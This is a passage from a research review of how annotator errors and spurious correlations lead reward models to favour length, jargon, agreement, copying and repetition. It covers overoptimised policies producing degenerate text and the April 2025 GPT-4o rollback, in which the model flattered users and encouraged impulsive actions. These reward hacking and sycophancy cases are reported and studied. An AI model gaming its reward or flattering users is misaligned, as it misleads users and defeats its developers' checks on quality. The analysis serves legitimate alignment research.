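Label errors almost tripled the divergence when distractors were present and raised it by only about 15% when they were not. Performance also suffered most when there were both errors and distractors. Both results are what one would expect if the errors had led the network to rely more on irrelevant inputs.

The distance between the learned and true rewards, which is zero when the two are equivalent, supports the same conclusion. On the training recordings, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward (0.136) than the reward learned from perfect labels (0.165). On the behaviour that the robots learned, the reward from noisy labels was farther from the true reward (0.164, compared with 0.130). A check on data like the training data would therefore have favoured the worse reward model.

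In the reaching task with the largest dataset, however, errors slightly reduced the divergence, from 7.4 to 6.7. That dataset's 52,326 comparisons were all the possible pairs of just 324 recordings. Comparing the same recordings more times would not remove an accidental correlation among them. Preference data for text usually cover far more distinct outputs, so accidental correlations with common features should be weaker.

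### Random errors under strong optimisation

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) studied overoptimisation in language models, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality declines. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges to label the data, flipped 25% of the labels, and trained much smaller reward models on them.

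They chose 25% because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. But two annotators disagree when only one of them is wrong, so if their errors are independent, a 25% disagreement rate implies that each is wrong about 15% of the time. Flipping 25% of the labels corresponds to a disagreement rate of 37.5%, which is near the upper end of the range they cite.

The noise made overoptimisation easier to produce. Coste and colleagues used noisy labels in one set of best-of-N tests, with up to 12,500 samples per prompt, because the decline in quality was hard to observe without them. When they trained a policy on a single noisy reward model, they needed a KL penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent the decline, and this stronger penalty also reduced quality considerably.

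Some of the damage seems to come from errors that different reward models share. Coste and colleagues found that averaging the scores of five reward models prevented overoptimisation in best-of-N sampling with clean labels, but not with noisy ones. All five had learned from the same flipped labels, in different random orders. Averaging can cancel mistakes that only one model makes, but not mistakes that all five learned from the same wrong labels. The accidental rewards for rare phrases described earlier would be shared mistakes of this kind, although Coste and colleagues did not look for particular features.

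Their sample outputs do suggest a spurious feature. When asked for the airport nearest to Seattle, a policy trained by reinforcement learning on a single reward model named the airport and then repeatedly called it a major hub. The researchers thought the reward model had learned to favour long answers regardless of content. But they do not say whether this example came from clean or noisy labels, so it cannot be attributed to the flips.

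In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) attribute reward models' reliance on superficial cues to an interaction between noisy annotations and neural networks' tendency to learn shortcuts. Among the experiments with errors that do not favour a feature, the robot feeding task supports such an interaction most directly, but it does not involve text or a large set of examples. Wu's results are consistent with an existing length preference that becomes more prominent as the reward for quality weakens. Gao and colleagues and Coste and colleagues measured the loss of quality but not which features accounted for it. Training text policies at several random flip rates, and recording the length and style of their outputs at equal KL divergence, would show whether random errors create new spurious rewards or mainly expose existing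 ones.

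## Studies of human annotators and of chat reward models

The direction of real annotators' mistakes affects whether a reward model learns spurious features more than the number of mistakes does. Published error rates give little information about direction, and different methods of estimating them produce very different rates for the same dataset.

### Estimated error rates

Pan and colleagues estimated the label noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding mislabelled data. Cleanlab flags an example when a classifier that was not trained on that example confidently predicts a different label from the recorded one.

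| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Examples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

A flag means only that the classifier's output conflicts with the label, and either could be wrong. HH-RLHF has 160,800 training pairs, but the count covers 321,600 examples, exactly twice as many. Pan and colleagues therefore appear to have treated each response as a separate example, labelled good if it won and bad if it lost. A classifier given one response at a time has no information about the other response in the pair. If both responses were good in 40% of pairs and both were bad in another 40%, a classifier that rated every response correctly would conflict with 40% of the labels, even if the annotators had made no mistakes.

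The method can also miss systematic errors. A classifier trained on labels that favour longer texts will learn that bias, so it will reproduce the annotators' mistakes and may flag correct labels that favour shorter texts as errors. Pan and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their method for filtering noise, which may fail when the wrong labels form a pattern that resembles a genuine one.

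Gao and colleagues took their range of 20 to 40% from disagreement rates in earlier papers. Crowdworkers disagreed with a reference judgement on 19 to 37% of pairs from MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions for testing chat models. Reward models disagreed with the labels of four other datasets on 21 to 37% of pairs. The rate for SHP, one of those four, was 26%, far below the share that Cleanlab flagged.

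These disagreement rates equal error rates only if the reference is always right. If two judges make independent errors equally often, a disagreement rate of 19% means each is wrong about 11% of the time, and a rate of 37% means about 25%.

HH-RLHF has attracted the most estimates:

| Measure | Rate |
|---|---|
| Wu's estimate of wrong labels | 10–15% |
| Language model judges disagree with the labels | About 28–30% |
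| The dataset's researchers disagree with its annotators | About 37% |
| Cleanlab flags the example | 39% |
| Wu's 50 participants disagree with the labels | 44% |

Wu infers the lowest figure from the 37% in the third row. The annotators' error rate would instead be about 25% if they and the researchers made errors independently and equally often, and 37% if the researchers were always right. The true rate is therefore very uncertain, and none of the five figures shows whether the errors favour longer, more confident or more agreeable responses.

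### Disagreement and legitimate taste

Some disagreement between annotators may not be error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Leaving out pairs where every annotator had only a slight preference or none, annotators preferred different responses in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. In 11% and 15% of all pairs, respectively, each response had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better.

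The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned causes, often several to one pair. Length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, format to 20% and 32%, an unclear request to 20% and 22%, and mistakes in the responses to 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and that developers are wrong to treat it as simple noise.

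Their evidence only partly supports this, because they inferred the causes from the texts instead of asking the annotators. A pair with one long and one short response looks like a disagreement about length whether an annotator wanted more detail or picked the longer text to save time. Pairs on which annotators disagreed also can't reveal a mistake that all of them made, because if everyone overlooked the same factual error, the pair would count as agreement.

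Whether a preference for long answers counts as noise also depends on the target judgement. A label that favours the longer answer is correct if developers want to know what each annotator likes, but it may be wrong if they want to know which answer is more accurate. Even correct labels can distort the policy. If 60% of annotators prefer the longer of two equally good answers, training can make the policy write long answers almost every time, as in the earlier example of hurried annotators. The 40% who prefer short answers would then hardly ever get one.

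Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one response nearly as strongly on divisive pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, and fairly strongly even on ties. On pairs that most annotators called equal, a public reward model with 27 billion parameters gave its favoured response an average win probability of 76%, compared with 84% on pairs with a clear winner. The favoured response gets at least 50% by definition, but 76% corresponds to a margin of about 1.2 points. If the tied responses were equally good, features unrelated to quality must have produced that margin.

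Combining several annotators' labels into a majority vote reduces independent mistakes on pairs with a clear winner, but it can strengthen a bias that the annotators share. Suppose each annotator independently has a 60% chance of picking the longer of two equally good texts. The longer text then wins 65% of votes among three annotators and 68% among five, so its bonus rises from 0.41 points with one annotator to 0.61 with three and 0.77 with five. Zhang and colleagues' reward models fit this account. On MultiPref ties, the average win probability was 66% after training on majority labels and 58% after training on every annotator's label.

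### Choice blindness

Wu tested whether annotators notice when someone changes their choice. Fifty crowdworkers each chose the better response in 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain why it was better. They objected in 18 of the 200 cases, so 91% of the swaps went unreported. Psychologists call this effect choice blindness, and had earlier found a similar rate, 87%, with photographs of faces.

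The 91% is not an error rate for preference labels, because each swap came after the participant had chosen, when an ordinary labelling system would already have stored the real choice. Many participants also seem to have remembered their reasons. The explanation fitted the response they had first chosen in 69 cases and the substitute in 42, and in 71 it was too vague to match to either. The page also showed only one response, whereas professional annotation tools often show both.

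The experiment suggests that annotators would seldom notice if faulty software recorded the wrong choice, and that an annotator's plausible explanation of a choice is weak evidence that they made it carefully. Wu describes a real recording fault, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that went unnoticed until months after the dataset's release. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

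But the swaps had no consistent direction, so they provide no evidence that annotators favour a particular feature. Wu also did not show participants the same pair twice, so we don't know how often they change their minds without manipulation. The 44% disagreement with the dataset's labels is more relevant to label quality, though it doesn't show whether the participants or the labels were wrong.

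### Assertive wording and missed errors

Researchers need a second, more careful set of judgements to show that human errors are systematic. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected one for *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They used hidden instructions to make language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in an assertive or cautious tone, and in complex or simple language. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each output, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

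The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more in assertive texts than in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

This is systematic label noise that favours assertive writing. It is stronger evidence than any overall error rate because the researchers compared the crowdworkers' judgements with more careful ones of the same outputs. However, the researchers knew what they were testing for, and they concede that their own annotations were not strictly unbiased. The study also used labels for individual errors and did not test how often an assertive but false answer beats a cautious but true one in a preference pair.

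A reward model trained on overall quality ratings could learn the bias. In an earlier part of the study, factual errors lowered these ratings much less than refusals to answer did. Annotators also failed to judge different qualities separately. They marked more factual errors in responses that answered the wrong question, although they had been told to judge facts independently of the request.

Ratings of assertiveness correlated with ratings of quality at 0.68. Good answers may sound more assertive, so this correlation alone doesn't demonstrate bias. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B, which was trained on a large amount of human preference data, wrote more assertively than other models at the same rated quality. They call this evidence preliminary. The models differ in many other ways, and they did not train a reward model to test whether it would learn the crowdworkers'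 bias.

### The rater-state hypothesis

Annotators' habits may also change with their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that stress makes annotators favour emotionally validating replies. This stress could come from distressing conversations in the preference task itself, or from content moderation work the same people do at other times. Their evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they say direct evidence from preference ranking is limited.

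They offer five predictions and a plan for an audit. They predict that the more distressing material annotators have been exposed to, the more they will prefer validating replies. Chat models trained on these annotators' labels should validate users most strongly in conversations about trauma or loneliness, and hardly more than usual in neutral ones. On prompts about distress, the models should also offer more validation relative to advice or redirection.

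Outsiders can test the predictions about chat models, but a developer might deliberately design a model to be warm in emotional conversations, which would produce much the same outputs. Only the prediction about exposure concerns the labels directly, and testing it requires company records of what each annotator saw and when. The hypothesis would lose support if annotators' preferences stayed stable over time once researchers had accounted for changes in topics, models and instructions.

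### Length in chat reward models

*A Long Way to Go* (2023) documented a strong preference for length in chat reward models. Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained reward models and policies on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions, and Stack ranks technical answers by their upvotes. For RLCD, a language model wrote one response to an ordinary prompt and another to a prompt that asked for something unhelpful, and the first was automatically labelled as better, without any annotators.

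| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response wins in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Pairwise accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Pairwise accuracy after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

They obtained the last row by sorting outputs into bands of 20 tokens and measuring how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT, policy training raised the average reward by 0.82 points and the average length from 100 to 230 tokens, but the reward rose by only 0.02 points among outputs of similar length. Few outputs from before and after training had similar lengths, so that comparison is fragile. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the share of the gain that remained among outputs of similar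 length rose to 15%, so most of the gain still came from length.

Balancing the data means discarding pairs until the longer response wins as often as the shorter one at every difference in length. Under the log-linear theory described earlier, this should make scores uncorrelated with length on the training pairs. The correlation was close to zero on WebGPT and Stack but hardly changed on RLCD. Accuracy on WebGPT fell almost to chance, which suggests that the original reward model had learned little apart from length, although the balanced one also had less training data.

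The effect on the trained policies was just as uneven. On Stack, the policy trained with balanced data wrote shorter answers than the starting model, and simulated judges preferred its answers to the standard policy's 57% of the time. On RLCD, the balanced-data policy's answers were only slightly shorter than the standard policy's and won 44% of comparisons.

Of the datasets studied, WebGPT has the labels that depend least on length, yet its reward models' scores correlate most strongly with length. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues recorded the reward margin of every training pair over several passes through the data. Most margins stayed near zero, so the models learned little from most pairs. Where the margin was large, the model had usually scored the longer response higher, whether or not the label agreed. The models seem to have learned to favor length from a small set of easy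 pairs and then strongly favored longer responses in other pairs.

One would expect this pattern if length is easier to learn than quality. However, when Singhal and colleagues removed the easy pairs and trained only on those with low margins, about half of the WebGPT data, the correlation fell only from 0.72 to 0.67.

Label noise could explain the WebGPT results, but the study does not establish it as the cause. Longer answers may have won because they were more informative, and nobody judged the answers again to check. RLCD shows that a strong length preference can arise without any annotator error, since the process that generated its pairs made the preferred responses longer.

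### Jargon, vagueness and lists

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, separated features such as length from quality more directly. They had a language model rewrite responses to make them longer, vaguer, more technical, more agreeable or more list-like. The model then rewrote each result to remove the added feature, so both versions in a pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority view with the scores of four reward models.

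The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39% of pairs on average. For vague and jargon-heavy responses, they disagreed more than 50% of the time, which is worse than chance. For lists, they disagreed only about 15% of the time, because they chose the list in nearly 90% of pairs and people usually preferred it too.

All four reward models were trained on the same public preference dataset, so the researchers looked for the same tendencies in 2,500 of its pairs. When only one response contained a list, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one contained jargon. If nothing else distinguished the responses, 54.4% would correspond to a reward bonus of only 0.18 points for jargon.

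Even a bonus that small could explain why the reward models so often score the jargon version higher in the test. The two versions of a response differ in little else, so a tiny bonus can decide nearly every pair. The test therefore measures how consistently a reward model favours a feature, but it is a poor measure of how large the bonus is. A small bonus can still matter in policy training. At λ = 0.05, a bonus of 0.18 points multiplies the odds of jargon by about 34.

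The case for label noise is somewhat stronger here than in the study of length, because new judges did not share the reward models' preference for jargon and vagueness. But those judges saw rewritten responses, not the training pairs. In ordinary data, jargon may come with greater expertise, so annotators could have produced the 54.4% even if they labelled every pair correctly. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not have careful judges relabel the training pairs, so their results could reflect either label noise or a correlation present in correctly labelled data.

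### Agreement with the user

Researchers can know which answer to a factual question is right without relying on annotators. Shapira and colleagues used questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, with a user's mistaken belief added to each. For each prompt, they compared public reward models' scores for 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and they used the results to divide the prompts in their best-of-N test. The responses that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

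These reward models are clearly wrong on many prompts, but a bias towards agreeing with the user may not be the reason. A reward model without that bias that recognised the right answer to 30% of the questions, and chose by chance on the rest, would still reward the mistake on 35% of prompts. Scoring the same answers after a neutral version of the question would show how much the user's opinion matters. The observed rate was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure, which suggests that social pressure has some effect.

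Shapira and colleagues did not trace the scores to particular labels either. They cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found in human preference data that annotators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. This makes biased labels a plausible contributor. Shapira and colleagues also suggest that annotators who write their own prompts may believe the mistakes in them, and so prefer answers that repeat them. Giving the same pairs to annotators who did not write the prompts would test this.

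Labels from language models could introduce a larger bias. When Bharadwaj and colleagues compared neutral responses with more agreeable versions, people chose the agreeable version about half the time, while three commercial language-model judges chose it in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs. Training labels from such judges would contain systematic noise relative to the human majority. A reward model trained on them would score the agreeable response 1.1 to 1.7 points higher than an otherwise equal one. The four reward models in the study chose agreeable responses about as often as people did.

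### The April 2025 rollback

ChatGPT showed a similar problem in April 2025. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on April 25. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

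The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer training data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user ratings can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes an earlier company statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

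A modest change in the weights of two rewards can reverse their combined effect. Suppose the main reward scores agreeable replies 0.3 points lower than others and the user ratings score them 0.6 points higher. Agreeable replies have a disadvantage of 0.075 points if the ratings make up 25% of the total, but an advantage of 0.06 points if they make up 40%. With λ = 0.05, increasing the weight from 25% to 40% raises the odds of an agreeable reply about fifteenfold. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI did not publish its own.

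OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the positive results. The user trial relied on the same kind of approval as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to detecting replies that pleased people without helping them.

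Whether the thumbs-up ratings were noisy depends on what they were meant to measure. They may have accurately recorded what users liked at the time, but as a measure of whether a reply was honest and useful, they would contain systematic errors in favour of agreement. OpenAI's account is consistent with such errors, but the company did not report training the same model without the new reward, so it is unknown how much of the change came from user ratings.

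## Cases from summarisation and translation

The causes of failures are easier to trace in summarisation and translation research than in the ChatGPT case, because the papers describe the labels, the reward and the resulting text. Labelling errors probably contributed to some of the failures below, but accurate labels or gaps in the data explain most of them at least as well.

### Copying in early summarisation

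Ziegler and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. They trained each main reward model on 60,000 labels, and for each label an annotator picked the best of four summaries. Much of the labelling took place while the policy was training, so annotators often judged its newest summaries.

The policies learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Policies that had first learned to imitate human-written summaries did so only 6% of the time for Reddit posts and 30% for news. The table gives a narrower measure of copying: the share of summaries that open with the source's first three words. It also gives the number of summaries, out of 30, that the researchers judged to contain only statements the source supports.

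| Model | Same opening, Reddit | Same opening, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.3% | 10.4% | 6 | 6 |
| Starting model, then reward training | 28.3% | 77.6% | 26 | 29 |
| Imitation of human summaries | 1.5% | 9.4% | 8 | 19 |
| Imitation, then reward training | 7.9% | 16.6% | 11 | 20 |

Reward training raised the odds of a copied opening to about thirty times the starting model's, for both Reddit posts and news. An increase of this size requires a reward gap of only 0.10 standard deviations for Reddit posts and 0.34 for news, calculated from the reweighting formula with the KL weights the researchers used.

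Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the instructions told annotators to penalise invented information but never mentioned copying. Annotators may also have looked for copied text as a quick check on accuracy, without considering whether the summary was any good.

If annotators preferred copied text because it was accurate, the labels were right. Only a fifth of the starting model's summaries were accurate, so a summary that copied a sentence would often have been the best of the four. Some comparisons put two summaries from the starting model beside two from the current policy, so once the policy had begun to copy, a careful annotator would usually have preferred its summaries for their accuracy.

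Later data from Stiennon and colleagues support this explanation. When they compared pairs of summaries from a fairly small model trained by imitation, their annotators chose the summary with more copied text 58% of the time, and the researchers did so 62% of the time. Careful judges therefore favoured copying at least as much as the annotators did, probably because the model paraphrased badly. With summaries from the researchers' best policy, the annotators' figure fell to 53%.

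The evidence for labelling errors comes from comparisons with human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues' annotators preferred the trained policy's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news. They also preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written summaries, 97% of the time for Reddit posts and 89% for news. The researchers concluded that the annotators were not judging the kind of quality the model was meant to learn.

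That conclusion is doubtful for news. Stiennon and colleagues' annotators also rated the article's first three sentences above the human-written summary, by 6.2 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale. The researchers examined the 20 comparisons, out of 143, in which the copied sentences won by the widest margins, and found the annotators' reasons sensible. Thirteen of the 20 human-written summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information not in the article. The summaries were originally highlights on news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline.

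Labelling errors are more likely for Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues report that copied sentences did poorly on these posts with their more closely supervised annotators. They had discarded posts whose human-written summaries were very short or very long, which may account for some of the difference. Agreement was also low in the earlier project. Two researchers picked the same summary of a Reddit post 61% of the time, but a researcher and an annotator did so only 38% or 46% of the time (the paper gives both figures). Chance agreement would be 25%.

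Accurate labels were probably enough to start the copying, and annotators' shortcuts probably strengthened it on Reddit posts. Measuring each contribution would require relabelling a sample of the original comparisons with instructions on how much copying is acceptable.

### Length and requests for advice

Stiennon and colleagues changed how they collected labels, sending comparisons to annotators in large batches between rounds of model training, which made quality easier to check. They trained the annotators, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed those who performed worst. Annotators also had to write down what they understood from each summary before they saw the post. On a test sample, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%).

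Training did not lead to heavy copying this time. The larger policy copied 46% of its word pairs from the post, slightly less than the 49% copied by the model it started from. The policy may have avoided heavy copying because it had first learned to imitate human-written summaries, rather than because the labels were better. In the earlier project, starting from a model trained this way had reduced whole-sentence copying of Reddit posts from 71% to 6%, even with the original labelling methods.

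A preference for length remained. In pairs of summaries from the same model, annotators chose the longer one 57% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher 60% of the time. In a more direct test, annotators edited summaries to improve them, and other annotators compared the versions. When the edit made the summary longer, annotators preferred the new version 89% of the time, and the reward model scored it higher equally often. When the edit made the summary shorter, annotators preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% or 66% of the time (the paper gives different figures in different places).

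The reward model thus gave more credit for length than annotators did. Labelling errors in favour of long summaries cannot easily explain this, since the annotators who judged the edits would probably have made similar errors. The reward model may have relied on length because it is easier to recognise than quality. Some of the annotators' preference for length was probably legitimate, because a longer summary can cover more of the post. Most likely, therefore, the reward model exaggerated a correlation between length and preference in mostly correct labels.

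The effect on the policy was moderate. Annotators preferred the larger policy's summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time, or about 65% after adjusting for length. The task's 48-token limit left the policy little room to write longer summaries.

The smaller reward model also gave higher scores to summaries that included a request for advice. Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to human-written summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories. The smaller model scored the version with the added question higher 66% of the time, and the larger model did so about 26% of the time. In many of the Reddit posts in the training data, the writer asks for advice, and a good summary of such a post should include the request. The labels on those posts could all have been correct, so the smaller model seems to have learned a natural correlation and applied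 it to a forum where it doesn't hold.

A larger reward model does not always make fewer mistakes of this kind. Given a post's title and the same title repeated twice, the smaller model scored the single title higher 85% of the time and the larger one only 58%.

### Summaries optimised too far

Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier reward model, each with a different KL penalty. As the penalty weakened, annotators at first liked the summaries more, then less. Eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the annotators' choices.

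The researchers published eight summaries from the policy with the highest KL divergence, about 250. All eight contain "negatively effecting", three question marks in a row and "pls". Most describe someone as acting "stubbornly", and several contain the non-word "postponees". The summaries still convey roughly what each post was about.

Missing data is the most plausible cause. The labels for this reward model covered summaries written by humans and summaries generated by imitation-trained models and lightly optimised policies, none of which had a KL divergence above 3.2. Annotators had probably never judged text like these eight summaries, so the reward model had no labels from which to learn to score such text low.

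A few mislabelled pairs could still have started the policy towards a particular phrase, as with the rare phrases in the theoretical examples. The reward model learned from about 47,000 comparisons, and the researchers released their dataset. Searching it for "pls" and similar expressions, then relabelling the pairs that contain them, would show whether wrong labels had favoured those expressions.

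### Two-token summaries

In the AgreeSum task, a system reads several articles on one topic and writes a summary that is faithful to all of them. Pang and colleagues trained a classifier on human judgements of whether a summary was faithful to an article, and it agreed with 79% of the held-out labels. When they used the classifier's score as the reward for a summariser, more than 90% of the resulting summaries were at most two tokens long.

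The researchers attribute this to missing data. The shortest summary in the labelled data had seven tokens, so the classifier had no labels, correct or wrong, for anything shorter. Wrong labels are therefore an unlikely cause.

However, more labels of the same kind might not have helped. As Pang and colleagues acknowledge, the articles arguably support a nearly empty summary, since it makes almost no claims. A careful annotator who judged only faithfulness could therefore have labelled a two-token summary "faithful", and a high score from the classifier would have been correct. The reward also needed to measure how much useful information a summary contains.

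A correlation in the labelled data may also have led the classifier to favour short summaries. Shorter summaries make fewer claims that could be wrong, so they were probably faithful more often. A classifier that had learned this pattern would apply it to summaries shorter than seven tokens. Checking how often summaries of different lengths were labelled "faithful" would show whether the pattern existed.

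### Metrics that track copying and length

Copying and length also influence automatic metrics, which developers can use as rewards. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) examines metrics that score a text without comparing it to a human-written example. Two of them, FactCC and DAE, estimate whether a summary is faithful to its source. FactCC was trained on article sentences that a program had altered, and DAE was trained partly on human annotations of individual words and the relations between them.

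The researchers compared these metrics with human ratings of news summaries from 16 systems and with density, a simple measure of copying that averages the length of the passages a summary takes from its source. FactCC's scores had a correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings and 0.59 with density. For DAE's scores, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.76. Density alone predicted the human ratings about as well as DAE did.

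They then tested how often each metric identified the more faithful of two systems. The last column covers only pairs in which both systems scored above 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness and copied relatively little.

| Metric | All pairs of systems | Faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density alone | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| New metric trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

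The existing metrics did worse than chance at ranking pairs of systems that copied little. Durmus and colleagues built the new metric by training a second network to predict density, a measure of copying, from the metric's internal representation, while adjusting that representation to make the prediction fail. The new metric ranked more of these pairs correctly than a version of FactCC built on the same kind of language model, which got 27.7% right. The improvement suggests that reliance on copying had caused many of the mistakes.

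The correlation between copying and faithfulness most likely arises naturally. Ziegler and colleagues' accuracy checks showed that copied sentences usually remain true, so copying predicts faithfulness even when every label is right. Careless annotators cannot have caused the correlation in FactCC, because a program produced its training labels. They could have influenced DAE, but the study does not test this.

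Some dialogue metrics produced scores that correlated with response length. On a set of everyday conversations, scores from DialogRPT, which was trained on Reddit replies and votes, had a correlation of 0.36 with response length and 0.03 with human ratings. On another set of conversations, a simple combination of length and perplexity predicted human ratings better than any of the learned metrics.

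Durmus and colleagues did not train policies on these metrics, so their results identify features that a policy could exploit but do not measure how much it would exploit them. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024) cites their findings and adds a length penalty to its own metric. The penalty factor is 0.98 when a summary is 30% as long as its source and 0.5 when it is 50% as long. That would discourage overly long summaries but not the two-token summaries in the AgreeSum case.

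### A word-level reward for translation

Pang and colleagues also trained a translation policy on a reward that scored individual tokens. The labels came from expert annotators, who marked the most serious errors, up to five, in each Chinese-to-English translation. The reward model learned to predict whether each token was outside these errors.

Annotators left 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") in the data unmarked. During reinforcement learning, the reward for an ellipsis stayed close to 1, the maximum, and the share of translations containing one rose above three quarters. The policy's BLEU score, which measures word and phrase overlap with a human reference translation, was 23.1 before reward training and never exceeded 21.0 in several runs with the learned reward.

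In other runs, the policy overused different expressions. In one, it began to use "conduct" in nonsensical sentences, such as one in which 66 countries "have been able to conduct the evidence" about a virus. The word made up only 0.01% of the labelled tokens, and about 95% of its uses carried no error mark. In another run, the policy overused "in accordance with". The researchers suspect that if they had blocked these expressions, the policy would have overused others.

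Pang and colleagues attribute this case to a naturally occurring correlation, not to labelling errors. The systems that produced the labelled translations probably used ellipses mostly where the source called for them, so annotators had little reason to mark them as errors. The reward model learned that ellipses are usually correct, but not that they are wrong when a policy inserts them elsewhere. Missing data also contributed, since the labelled data probably contained few misplaced ellipses.

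The reward for a translation was the sum of its token scores, which also encouraged this behaviour because each extra token that looked safe added almost a full point. The KL weight was 0.1, so if the starting model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing an ellipsis at a given position, always writing one there would incur a penalty of about 0.1 × ln 1,000, or 0.69 points, which is less than the ellipsis would add to the reward. Even with correct token scores, the sum would reward the policy for adding harmless words. Averaging the scores would have weakened this incentive.

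### Errors that the annotators left unmarked

The annotation rules could have added some systematic label noise. According to *Experts, Errors, and Context*, which describes how experts annotated the first part of this data, annotators had to mark only the five most severe errors when a passage contained more. The reward model then treated the tokens in the unmarked errors as correct. A needless ellipsis is usually a minor error, so it would be among the first to go unmarked.

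The limit of five errors probably mattered in few passages. The paper's average scores work out to about two errors per passage for machine translations from Chinese. Long or very poor translations would have reached the limit, but most others would not.

Differences between annotators could have mattered more. The six professional translators who annotated the Chinese–English data had similar workloads and saw about the same number of passages from each system. For fluency errors, which include punctuation errors, the strictest annotator deducted an average of 1.13 points per passage and the most lenient deducted 0.33. Either the lenient annotators missed many small errors or the strict ones marked acceptable text.

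The researchers' classification would hold even if the annotators missed many errors. If the true number of wrong ellipses were three times the number marked, about 95% of ellipses would still be correct. Unmarked errors may have raised the reward for an ellipsis slightly, but an ellipsis would have looked nearly as safe with accurate labels. Experts could check this by re-annotating a random sample of the ellipses with no limit on how many errors they can mark.

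### Repetition and the universal hotel review

BLEURT is a learned metric that compares a translation with a human reference. Pang and colleagues used a small version of it as the reward for a German–English translation model. This version was trained on human ratings from the annual WMT translation competitions. The average BLEURT score rose from 63.9 to 65.5, an apparent improvement in translation quality.

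For sources longer than 180 tokens, however, the translations became more and more repetitive, and BLEURT did not penalise this. During the first 45,000 training steps, translations in which over 40% of the three-word sequences were repeats scored 42.7 on average, compared with 42.3 for those with less than 20%. These averages mix texts from different stages of training, so the small difference may mean nothing, but they show no sign of the large penalty that the repetitive translations deserved. Repetition also remained a problem under a strong KL penalty.

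The researchers attribute the failure to missing data. Only 58 of the 247,157 rated translations were this repetitive, and about 0.01% were longer than 180 tokens. Annotators may well have given those 58 translations low ratings, but there were too few for the metric to learn to recognise repetition. Detecting repetition requires comparing phrases across a long text, which is harder to learn than recognising the final digit shared by the mislabelled Sudoku grids.

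*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) reports a more extreme failure. Yan, Wang and colleagues trained translation models against several metrics, one at a time. For each source sentence, the training method compared 12 candidate translations and made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

An English–German model trained using BLEURT often produced the same hotel review instead of a translation. Across 3,003 test sentences, it produced one German text praising a hotel's location and helpful staff 689 times and a version that differed only in capitalisation 386 times, which together made up more than a third of its output. BLEURT gave the review a score of 0.87 when the reference translation was "123" and 0.90 when it was "a".

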